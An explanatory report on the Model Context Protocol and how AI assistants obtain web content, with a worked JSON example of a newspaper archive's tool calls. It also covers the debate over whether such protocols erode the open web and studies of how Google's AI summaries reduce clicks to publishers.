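# The Model Context Protocol and the open web: how AI assistants reach information, and what it means for publishers and websites

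## The open web, AI assistants and the claim that protocols will erode it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic announced it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) as a single replacement for the custom connections that developers had been building for every new data source. Its competitors OpenAI and Google later said they would support it. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT let people put questions to a language model in conversation. Through MCP, an assistant can query a newspaper archive or a hotel's booking system directly, without the user opening a web page. Some writers expect this to erode the open web, while others think it could give website owners some control, and perhaps payment, that they lack today.

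The open web is the part of the internet that anyone can read, link to and publish on without asking permission. Anil Dash (2026), in *Endgame for the Open Web*, emphasizes publishing: anybody can make something with free tools and share it with the world. Joost de Valk, in *Defending the open web is not enough*, a reply to Dash, emphasizes reading, so he counts a blog on a commercial hosting service but not a post inside Facebook. He thinks the technical open web is fine but the economic open web, the chance to publish independently, find an audience and make a living from it, is collapsing.

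Openness also comes in degrees. In *Some Thoughts on the Open Web*, Mark Nottingham (2026) gives the example of a site that makes readers log in after three articles. He also notes that people disagree about whether a site that blocks certain machines is still part of the open web. He does not settle the question, but says such blocking is now very common.

### The search bargain

Publishers, meaning anyone whose work or business is making content available, put it on open pages for various reasons. Nottingham lists contributing to a commons, building a reputation, selling advertising and tempting readers to subscribe. Search engines served these aims for much of the web by sending visitors. A search engine uses a crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, and copies what it finds into an index. It then shows people links, and each click produces a referral visit, a visit to a website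 that begins on another site or service. Websites earned advertising revenue or subscriptions from these visitors, and sites such as Wikipedia found volunteer editors and donors among them.

Jason Willems, in *AI Is Quietly Reversing 20 Years of Progress Toward an Open Internet* (2026), calls the exchange between websites and search engines an "implicit contract". In an interview that Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *The Agentic Web and Original Sin* (2025), the journalist Nilay Patel said that a site opening itself to search engines gets visitors in return, but almost never money, and can earn from those visitors however it chooses.

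Nobody signed such a contract, which is one reason its scope is now in dispute. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports two organisations' argument that publishers let Google crawl their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results, and that using the same pages for generative AI goes beyond that consent. The consent was never entirely free either. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, told the CMA that publishers must allow Google's crawler if they want people to find them.

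This dispute involves two older web technologies, robots.txt and APIs. Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should avoid. Under the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard that defines the file, crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules, but the rules are not a form of access authorisation. By September 2026, about 13 per cent of 668,523 sampled websites had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or actions from another in a structured form, without going through a page made for human readers. The API's owner can require a key, limit the number of requests, charge for them or shut the API down.

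### Four routes to an answer

To get information, an assistant can draw on its training data, fetch a page while answering, operate a website through a browser, or call a tool. These methods differ in what the site's owner sees, controls and earns.

Before anyone asks a question, the AI company's crawler gathers pages in bulk and the model learns from them. Site owners can see the crawler in their server logs (OpenAI's is called GPTBot) and can use robots.txt to ask it to stay away. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to honour one shared signal against training, so that owners need not write a rule for each AI company. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic would do the same. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI had not yet put it into practice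 when it made the announcement. The signal governs how content is used and does not stop crawling. It also does not apply to content that models have already learned from. Even the CMA, which in June 2026 ordered Google to let publishers opt out of training, did not make Google remove material already in its models. Owners never learn which answers drew on their pages, and they earn nothing without a licence. According to De Valk, licences have gone to companies such as the Financial Times, News Corp and Reddit, most of which had put up paywalls years before.

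AI assistants can fetch web pages while answering a question to find information the model did not learn in training. OpenAI uses two programs to do this. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features. Site owners can block it in robots.txt, but their sites will then be left out of ChatGPT's search answers except as navigational links. ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it. Because a person triggers the request, OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply". PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reported that in December 2025 the company removed wording that had placed ChatGPT-User under robots.txt. Owners can still identify the program by its name and published network addresses, and block it at the server.

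Publishers have had a harder choice with Google, because the same crawl supplies both ordinary search results and the AI-written summaries above them. The CMA's order requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from the summaries without being penalised in the rest of search. According to the CMA's summary of the order, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to provide controls over single pages. In return for supplying an answer this way, a site gets visits through the links in it. Willems expects few such visits, since readers who already have the answer gain little by clicking.

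A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps on a person's behalf, using ordinary web pages by clicking buttons and filling in forms as a person would. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Matt Southern, 2026) describes a newer technique intended to spare agents from relying on visual clicks. To a site's owner, the agent can look much like a customer. AI browsers run on millions of consumers' own devices, as the software company Scrunch (2025) points out, so the visit need not come from a recognisable data centre. The available defences are logins, puzzles that test for a human visitor and software that detects bots, but Willems notes that these also frustrate legitimate readers. A shop still gets its sale from an agent's visit, but a site that depends on advertising gets a page view in which nobody sees the advertisements.

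A tool call is a structured request that a model makes to an outside program. Under MCP, that program is an MCP server, through which the owner of data or a service offers it to AI applications. This route exists only if there is a server. The owner chooses what to expose and to whom, sees the requests arrive, and can require a login or a contract first. *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) adds that publishers can see the questions people ask, which the other routes rarely offer and from which a newsroom could learn what people want to know and cannot find.

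In principle, then, the tool call is the best of the four for the owner, but it has two drawbacks. Thompson complained in May 2025 that neither MCP nor NLWeb, a related proposal from Microsoft, had a native way to pay, so an owner who wants money has to arrange it separately. Offering an official channel also doesn't stop AI companies from scraping. According to CJR, Wikipedia offered a paid API for years while AI companies went on scraping its pages without paying.

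### The erosion claim

Several writers have contributed to the claim that protocols will erode the open web, but few make the whole argument, which is set out below.

1. People get answers from assistants without visiting the sites that the answers came from.
2. Those sites lose the revenue, or the contributors, that the visits used to bring.
3. Owners move their best material from public pages to logins and machine interfaces.
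4. A few assistant makers decide which sources people reach.

Steps 1 and 2 can happen through training and page fetching alone, without any protocol, and Google's summaries reduce visits whether or not publishers run MCP servers. A fall in traffic is therefore poor evidence against MCP. The protocol may still add slightly to that fall, since the AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025), by Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, suggests that access to more tools may be increasing the use of the leading chatbots. But evidence of the protocols' own effect would have to come mainly from steps 3 and 4.

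The retreat from public pages in step 3 also began without MCP. Willems describes it as a rational response by owners who see machines use their work without sending visitors back. They block bots, require logins, and use APIs to license data to large AI companies rather than to serve developers. De Valk describes a similar retreat in news, where by his figures 77 per cent of publishers now focus on subscriptions, and calls it an exodus rather than an attack. Nottingham argues that nobody can forbid it, because openness is voluntary, and that owners will leave when they no longer benefit from it.

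Until now, a publisher that closed its pages usually lost the audience that reached it through machines, as well as its casual readers. With an MCP server, it can close the pages and still reach people through their assistants, so it has less to lose by closing them. The public then loses free access, and Willems points out that search engines and the Internet Archive cannot preserve material behind a login and that nobody can read it anonymously. These losses don't follow if the server only duplicates pages that stay public, so the effect in any particular case depends on what happens to the public page once the server is running.

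A software developer who blogs as bjro makes the fullest argument for step 4, using Booking.com as an example. Hotels joined the site for some extra reservations at low risk, but once travellers began their searches there, a hotel that left became invisible. The developer concedes that MCP has no built-in gatekeeper, but notes that HTTP, the open protocol that carries web pages, has none either, and Google still controls most of search. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss draw the same lesson from the web and from email. Willems adds that a newcomer could once build a search engine by crawling the open web, but in a web of licensed archives it must first be able to afford the licences.

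bjro is also frank about how often such predictions fail. Most platforms never gain this kind of hold over their suppliers, business software never passed through a single point of discovery, and the whole argument depends on people forming the habit of asking an assistant first. Some will also name the source they want, much as some travellers ask for a particular airline.

There is some early evidence of concentration among MCP servers. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,874 servers and found that ten of them held 45.7 per cent of the stars given by users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure developers' interest more than use, and the finding does not show how much power AI assistants have over the servers.

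### The critics and the optimists

In his March 2026 essay, the best-known recent warning, Dash blames bots that scrape sites without consent, summaries that replace visits, AI companies that ignore robots.txt, and platforms that lock down their APIs. The essay is hardly about protocols, and neither he nor Willems names MCP. Both their essays support the first three steps of the chain, and Willems's also supports the fourth, but neither shows that a protocol is the cause.

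Andy Budd (2025), in *Will AI Agents Kill the Web as We Know It?*, gives MCP a central part. He expects agents to stop clicking through pages and instead ask a site which actions it supports. The web would then split into an invisible layer for machines, running on protocols such as MCP, and a layer for people that has to be worth visiting for its own sake. Budd thinks the web will survive this, as some shops survived online retail by becoming places people enjoy. But his examples are flights, hotel rooms and restaurant tables, where the seller gets paid even if nobody sees the website. A newspaper that depends on page views for its income would lose that income. In *If AI helps to kill the open web what will replace it?* (2025), the journalist Mathew Ingram worries that MCP and NLWeb could make the web useful only to agents, with nothing to pay the people who write it.

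Dash had welcomed MCP ten months before his warning. In *MCP is the coming of Web 2.0 2.0*, Dash (2025) compares it to the 2000s, when sites such as Flickr offered open APIs and outsiders could build on them. The large social networks later shut their APIs, which ended a product his own company had built. He hoped that programmers' enthusiasm for AI would push such platforms to open up again, for any purpose and not only for language models. He called the protocol itself "kinda mid" and warned that its security risks were enormous and that users could not see what a platform did with their data. The two essays are compatible, since this one is about whether programs can access a service and the later one is mostly about who pays for public pages. But in the later essay Dash reports that owners are closing APIs partly in response to abuse by AI systems, which is a reason to doubt his earlier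 hope.

Gunnar Grimnes takes up the same hope in *Is MCP a sign of the reopening of the internet?* (2026), written for the technology company Bakken & Bæck. He argues that customers now expect a product to work with their agents, and that they have good reason to choose another if it lacks an API or an MCP server. His examples include the software his company uses for holidays and time tracking, and the design tool Figma. The firms behind these products already have paying customers, so opening up costs them little and may win business. A publisher that relies on advertising gives away what it sells if it opens up. Grimnes recognises this and hopes that the advertising-funded internet is ending too, but he does not say what would fund articles in its place.

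*Is the MCP protocol becoming the common foundation of smart, decentralised search?* (Tony, 2026) makes an optimistic case that does fit publishers. Tony, who runs a small technology site with its own MCP server, contrasts the protocol with a search engine that copies the web into one central index. Under MCP, each publisher keeps its data, and the assistant queries many servers when a user asks a question and can pass on the source and licence with the answer. A statistics office or a small specialist site could then supply answers to people's assistants without a central index. This is nearly the reverse of step 4, and which one happens depends largely on who chooses the servers an assistant consults.

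## The Model Context Protocol: how a question reaches a source

When Anthropic launched MCP, it argued that the custom connections MCP was designed to replace were hard to scale. A source that wanted to reach the users of several assistants needed a separate connection for each assistant.

Suppose four assistants need to reach 25 newspaper archives. Without a standard, developers have to build a separate connection for each pair, or 4 × 25 = 100 connections. With a standard, each assistant and each archive needs only one piece of software that supports it, or 4 + 25 = 29 pieces. For M assistants and N sources, a standard reduces the work from M × N connections to M + N pieces of software. Small sources probably gain the most, because an assistant maker might build a custom connection for a national newspaper but is unlikely to build one for a local paper.

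OpenAI had offered two partial solutions in 2023. With function calling, a developer describes functions to the model, the model replies with a function's name and input values, and the developer's own program runs the function. ChatGPT plugins let outside services connect to ChatGPT. Both worked only with OpenAI's products, so a newspaper that had built a plugin still had to build a separate connection for the next assistant. MCP still lets the model request functions, and it standardises how the AI application sends those requests to somebody else's program.

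The sum M + N counts software but not permission, since an assistant maker can still decide which servers to offer its users. It also leaves out the work many sources did years ago to build an API. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an earlier study by Mastouri and colleagues, which found that 89 per cent of 116 official MCP servers relied at least partly on an existing API. Nearly all their tools simply passed requests on to an API, and they typically exposed only about a fifth of what it could do. A source with a good API can therefore add a server with little work, while a newspaper with no searchable archive has to build the search first.

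### Hosts, clients and servers

The official documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude or ChatGPT. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages with that server alone. A server can run on the user's own computer, for instance to read local files, or on its owner's machines, where clients reach it over HTTP. A publisher's server would normally run on the publisher's machines.

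A server can offer:

- **Tools**, which are functions that the model can ask to run, such as a search of an archive.
- **Resources**, which are pieces of data with an address, such as an article or a list of the years an archive covers. A client can list them and read them.
- **Prompts**, which are reusable templates for working with the model, such as one for comparing a newspaper's coverage of two elections.

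Tools matter most here, because the model can find and call them by itself in response to a user's question.

### One question, step by step

An invented newspaper, the Northport Gazette, sells subscriptions to an archive going back to 1921. A subscriber who has switched on the Gazette's connector in her assistant asks why Northport closed its tram lines and how the council voted. The simplified messages below follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the official specification page for the 28 July 2026 revision. They use the JSON-RPC format, in which a request names a method and the reply repeats the request's number.

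First, the client asks the Gazette's server which tools it has.

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with a list, in this case of one tool.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "search_articles",
      "description": "Search the Northport Gazette, 1921 to today. Returns article text with date and author.",
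      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "query": { "type": "string" },
          "from_year": { "type": "integer" },
          "to_year": { "type": "integer" }
        },
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` defines the values the tool accepts. The `ttlMs` field specifies how long the client can expect the list to stay fresh, here 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), so the host need not request it again for every question. The host combines the Gazette's tool with those of all the other connected servers and makes them available to the model. If there are very many tools, the host can load them progressively instead of all at once.

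Next, the model reads the descriptions and decides whether to use a tool. It might instead answer from its training data, search the web or choose another newspaper's archive. The Gazette can influence this choice only through its tool list, mainly the tool's name and description. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

Here the model picks `search_articles` and fills in the arguments. The client sends them to the server.

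```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_articles",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "council vote tram closure",
      "from_year": 1950,
      "to_year": 1965
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
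        "name": "example-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Every request should include the `_meta` block, which is left out of the first one above to save space. The block must give the protocol version and the client's capabilities, meaning the optional features the client supports. The assistant's name is optional but recommended.

Before searching, the server checks the subscriber's login. Logins are optional in MCP, so a free archive could do without them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure for servers that use them. When the subscriber first connected, her client sent a request without credentials. The server refused it with the standard HTTP code 401 and directions to an authorisation server, the system that handles logins. The client then opened a browser window, where she logged in to her Gazette account and approved the connection.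 The authorisation server issued an access token, a string of characters that the client now sends in the header of every request. The Gazette's server must check each time that the token is valid and meant for it. The server may also list different tools for different permissions, so the newspaper could reserve full-text search for the subscribers who pay most.

The token is in order, and the server returns what it found.

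```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Northport Gazette, 12 March 1958, by R. Hale. The council voted 14 to 9 last night to close the tram lines, citing the cost of new track..."
      },
      {
        "type": "resource_link",
        "uri": "https://gazette.example/1958/03/12/trams",
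        "name": "Council votes to close tram lines"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host passes this to the model, which writes that the council closed the lines in 1958, by 14 votes to 9, because new track cost too much. The model may or may not mention the Gazette.

Before the July revision, the exchange started with a handshake, and the server could then open a session, a continuing connection with its own identifier. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has looked after the protocol since Anthropic donated it in December 2025, explains that a server using sessions had to keep track of which client it was connected to. If its owner ran several copies, the network had to send each client back to the same copy. The revision removed the handshake and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement, any copy of a server can now handle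 any request. That makes a server easier to run on ordinary web hosting, which should help small publishers as well as the large companies that pressed for the change. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can issue a reference number that the model sends back with later calls.

### What the archive's owner learns

| Stage | What the Gazette receives | What it does not receive |
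|---|---|---|
| The subscriber asks her question | Nothing | Her wording and the earlier conversation |
| The client lists the tools | The protocol version, the client's capabilities, her token and usually the assistant's name | Her question |
| The model chooses a tool | Nothing | Any sign that the model considered the Gazette and passed it over |
| The client calls the tool | The tool's name, the arguments and her token | The reason for the search |
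| The model writes the answer | Nothing | The answer, any credit or link in it, and whether she read it |

The Gazette therefore sees search terms that the model wrote, which qualifies the view, reported by CJR, that publishers can see the questions people ask. The terms may closely resemble the subscriber's question, or they may come from one of several searches the model made for a larger task. Through MCP, the newspaper may learn more about what she was looking for than it would on its own website, but it learns nothing about her reading. On its website, it would see which article she opened and whether she went on to another.

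This is partly deliberate. A design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. But a server can still request more. The Gazette could add an argument called `full_question` to its tool, with a description requesting the user's exact words, and a model might well supply them. As a safeguard, the specification recommends that hosts show users what a call contains before sending it.

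The Gazette also cannot be sure from the message which assistant is calling. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the client reports its own name and the protocol does not verify it, so servers should not base security decisions on it. Servers also must not assume that two requests over the same connection belong to one conversation. But if the login token identifies the reader's account, the Gazette can link her requests and compile a record of everything her assistants have searched for in its archive. A free server without logins would collect much less information about its readers, leaving them more privacy.

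A host can give server owners more information than the protocol provides. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a dashboard for owners of connectors in Anthropic's directory. It shows how many people adopt a connector, what errors and delays occur, and which Claude products people use it in. This helps owners run a server, but a publisher would also want to know how often answers name it and how often readers follow a link. Anthropic does not list either among the dashboard's uses.

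### MCP Apps

In the exchange above, the Gazette supplies text and the assistant decides what appears on the screen. MCP Apps, an official extension launched in January 2026, lets a server show its own interface inside the chat. A travel company could display a seat map, and the Gazette could display the 1958 article under its own masthead, with the photographs and a button for related stories.

The interface is a small HTML page. The host displays it in a sandboxed frame, a part of the window that cannot access the rest of the application, as the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explained when it previewed the July revision. The server declares its page templates in advance so the host can inspect them, and any user action in the frame that requires the server passes through the host. If the subscriber presses the button for related stories, the Gazette receives another tool call and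 so learns a little about what she did with the first result.

For publishers, this makes up for some of what they lose when a model rewrites their text. The newspaper's name appears however the model words its answer, and readers see the article as its editors laid it out. But readers are still inside the assistant, so the Gazette's website records no visit. An extension also works only if both the host and the server support it, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) explains. The Gazette would still have to return plain text for assistants that don't.

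### Credit, links and payment

The base protocol does not require a host to credit, link to or pay a source. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a text result needs only its type and the text itself. A server may add a link, as the Gazette did, but the link goes to the client, and the host does not have to show it to the user. Optional annotations can give a result's intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but they have no standard field for an author, a licence or a price. The protocol's official documentation index, in a version from before the July revision, lists no page or formal proposal devoted to attribution or payment.

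Like MCP, HTTP has no rule about credit. But someone who follows a web link arrives at the publisher's page, which carries its name, advertisements and subscription offers. A tool call returns the article's text without the rest of the page, so a publisher that wants credit has to ask for it separately.

The Model Context Protocol documentation likewise leaves AI applications to decide how to manage the text they receive. Copyright law and any contract between the two companies determine whether an assistant maker may store the Gazette's article, use it in an answer to somebody else, or train a model on it. The five-minute limit in the example applies to the list of tools, not to articles.

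The Gazette can put its name and the date at the start of every text it returns and ask in the tool's description that answers cite them, though the model may not do so. It can also restrict the server to paying subscribers. The specification requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, and a low limit would slow bulk copying of the archive.

A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user something, if the client supports it. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, the host puts the question to the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the MCP project's release announcement, the head of product at the database company Supabase gives the example of asking users to confirm the cost of a new project before a tool creates it. The Gazette could ask a non-subscriber to approve the price of a single article in the same way, but the payment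 would have to go through another system. Developers are already building such systems. Chidambaram and colleagues found 394 software projects that combine MCP with cryptocurrency payments.

A later extension could add payment or attribution to MCP, but hosts would not have to support it. In late 2026, the maintainers worked on an extension for moving files, which *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) describes as experimental and optional.

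### How many servers there are, and how much people use them

Figures for MCP's size can refer to published servers, downloads of the software for building them, or actual use. Published servers are the easiest to count, but many are empty or abandoned.

Over 14 days in 2025, Guo, Hao and colleagues crawled six marketplaces, which are websites that list MCP software, and collected 17,630 entries (*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025). They discarded inactive copies of other projects, placeholders and entries without executable code, which left 8,401 valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). More than half of the listings were therefore invalid or of little value. On MCP Market, a large marketplace, only 26.4 per cent of 14,280 server records were valid.

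Developers had updated 40.9 per cent of the valid servers in the previous 90 days, but 21.9 per cent had been inactive for more than a year. The second figure is odd, because MCP was only 13 months old at the end of 2025. Perhaps the marketplaces listed projects older than the protocol, or some of the dates were wrong. Four in five clients could connect to only one server at a time, far short of an assistant that consults dozens of archives. That figure describes the clients on these marketplaces and may not apply to the major assistants.

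Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 for 24 variants of the protocol's name and found 148,919 distinct repositories, or software projects. They kept the 33,319 that contained code, had been active since the start of 2025 and had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 380 by hand and judged 96.8 per cent to be genuine projects rather than toys or experiments.

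Of the 33,319 repositories, 49.5 per cent date from the first half of 2026, with a peak of 4,026 new ones in March. The fall after March is probably due to the method, since newer projects had had less time to attract stars and contributors. The researchers also counted 802 academic publications about MCP, which peaked in the same month.

The two studies used different sources and filters, so the fourfold difference between their counts doesn't show that the number of servers quadrupled in a year. The GitHub figure also includes clients, developers' utilities and applications that merely use MCP, and it leaves out servers whose code is private, as a newspaper's might well be.

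News does not seem to be a large part of what developers build in public. The researchers used software to sort the 28,325 repositories with enough English documentation into topics. By far the largest topic, with 13,393 repositories, was general tooling for MCP itself. The other 14 included email, finance, databases, travel booking and law, but not news or publishing. The "Media" topic covers software for images, audio and video. More than a quarter of the repositories fitted no topic, and some of those may be publishers' servers.

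Another 331 repositories concern web crawling and scraping. Anyone can write an MCP server that fetches other people's pages and passes them to an assistant. A site's owner has no more control over such a server than over any other scraper, so the spread of MCP does not by itself mean that more publishers have gained the control described above.

Download counts are much larger. Developers usually build servers and clients with a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code. During the protocol's first year, Anthropic reported over 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project reported close to half a billion downloads a month, while Anthropic reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. These figures are good evidence that developers have adopted the protocol, but they don't measure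 the number of people or servers, because automated systems may download the same kit each time they rebuild a program.

There is less evidence of actual use. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers and that millions of people used them every day. It did not say how many calls these people made or which servers received them. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in the Model Context Protocol project's announcement that agents now made nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. Salesforce counted 4.5 million MCP calls in the first weeks of a service it launched in April 2026. Both companies sell to paying business customers who need to reach their own data. None of these figures measures how many calls go to publishers or how often a call replaces a visit to a web page.

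## Google's AI summaries: how much traffic websites lose without any protocol

In May 2024, six months before Anthropic announced MCP, Google made AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, a standard part of its search results in the United States. The summaries draw on pages Google has already crawled, so publishers don't need to run a server or sign an agreement to be included. Websites would lose visits to AI Overviews even if MCP did not exist, so the summaries are a useful baseline for judging the protocols.

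### Where the answers and links come from

Google makes an AI Overview by using its ordinary ranking systems to find pages that match the search and a custom version of its Gemini model to summarise them. The summary appears above the usual results and links to a few sources, which Google says come from "top web results". According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google shows a summary when it has high confidence in the answer and thinks the summary adds something to ordinary search, but it does not publish its criteria. Overviews appeared in 43 per cent of searches by mid-2026, up from 15 per cent a year earlier, according to the traffic-measurement company Similarweb (Drecksler, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches*).

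AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation in which Gemini answers the user's query and any follow-up questions. Links appear within the answer, for example as cards or in a carousel (*Google AI Mode traffic data comes to Search Console*, 2025). AI Mode is still much less common than AI Overviews. It accounted for 6.8 per cent of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data (Goodwin, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, 2026).

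### What an overview does to clicks

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of the pages with an AI overview and 15 per cent of those without one, The Decoder reported in *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. They clicked a source inside the overview on only 1 per cent of the pages that had one.

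These figures show a correlation. Google chooses which searches get an overview, and it may choose those that would have led to few clicks anyway, such as questions with a one-line answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same click rates, says that its data cannot support causal claims.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed any AI overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. The experiment ran from 7 January to 10 February 2026 and collected up to two weeks of data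 per person.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an overview** | | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% | – |
| **Searches that do not** | | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% | – |
| **All searches** | | | |
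| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches with no such click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

*Clicks on advertisements are not included.*

When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks to outside sites by 38 per cent. Agarwal and Sen gave a revised figure of 39.8 per cent in August 2026. On searches that triggered no overview, the control group and the group with hidden overviews behaved almost identically, which suggests that the extension changed nothing besides hiding the overviews. Over 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change to Google or were unsure.

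When the experiment hid the overviews, searches that would have had one produced almost as many clicks as the rest (0.61 against 0.66). So in this sample, Google was not mainly putting overviews on searches that would have led to few clicks anyway. Overviews therefore probably caused most of the gap in Pew's study too.

Overviews appeared in about 42 per cent of searches, so the loss across all searches was smaller, at about a fifth (0.52 clicks with overviews against 0.64 without). This is the best available estimate of how much traffic websites as a whole lose to overviews, and the loss should grow if Google shows overviews more often. The estimate is limited because the participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and the experiment did not cover phones.

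The AI Mode result is less reliable because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, and those who stayed may not be typical. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have inflated AI Mode's click rate, but it was still the lowest of the three.

### A natural experiment on Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to English Wikipedia articles with search visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. Google launched overviews in the United States in May 2024, before most of Europe. If overviews reduce visits, visits to the English articles should have fallen relative to the German and French ones after the launch.

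Visits to the English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to the German articles and 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones, or about 100 million visits a month. These figures understate the effect on people who could see AI overviews, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, it would be roughly 13 per cent of their search visits.

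This design can show cause only if the English articles would otherwise have followed the same trend as the German and French ones. The researchers found no significant relative decline in the months before the launch. However, a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5 per cent, three times as large. They treat that comparison only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition's readership is so different. The size of the loss is therefore less certain than the two similar European estimates suggest.

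### What publishers' own traffic shows

Chartbeat, which measures traffic on news sites, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published the figure in its January 2026 trends report, which the University of Oxford summarises in *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The fall in the United States was 38 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Media leaders expect 43% more traffic losses as AI reshapes journalism*.

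These are large losses, but they don't show how much AI Overviews contributed. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that search visits were down by only 21 per cent since May 2023. If the two figures cover the same sites, visits in November 2024 must have been about 18 per cent higher than in May 2023. The United States held a presidential election that November, so the one-year comparison probably starts from an unusually high point.

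Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21 per cent over the same year. Discover has its own AI features, but its readers don't see an overview above search results, so something else was probably also reducing Google's traffic to news sites. Nic Newman, who wrote the Reuters Institute report, said it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews", as quoted in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*.

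The most widely quoted figure for searches that end without a click comes from SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). SparkToro, a marketing research company, estimated that 68 per cent of American Google searches ended this way in the first four months of 2026, up from 60 per cent in 2024. It warns that part of the rise may be due to a change in the panel of users. Its figure for ten years ago, from yet another panel, is about 45 per cent, so many searches ended without a click long before Google wrote summaries. In the experiment, half of searches ended without a click even with the overviews hidden.

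Traffic estimates from outside companies need particular care in causal questions. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) uses a simulation to show that when a company changes how it measures traffic, an apparent effect can be exaggerated, shrunk or even reversed while the real traffic stays the same. It concludes that such estimates are better for descriptions and comparisons of size than for causal claims.

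### Which sites lose most

The loss of traffic seems to depend heavily on the type of content. Newman wrote that Google had largely kept overviews out of hard-news searches, perhaps because of the risk of errors. Lifestyle publishers felt the loss most, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026). A summary can probably replace a recipe or a travel tip more easily than a report on breaking news.

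Traffic losses also vary with a publisher's size. Small publishers lost 60 per cent of their search traffic, according to Chartbeat data from March 2026 in PPC Land's *News sites are dying*. This is again a correlation, and changes in Google's rankings could also have hurt small sites.

In the experiment, the highest-ranked sites lost the most clicks. When an overview was at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. Sites that worked for years to rank first on Google therefore get much less traffic from these searches.

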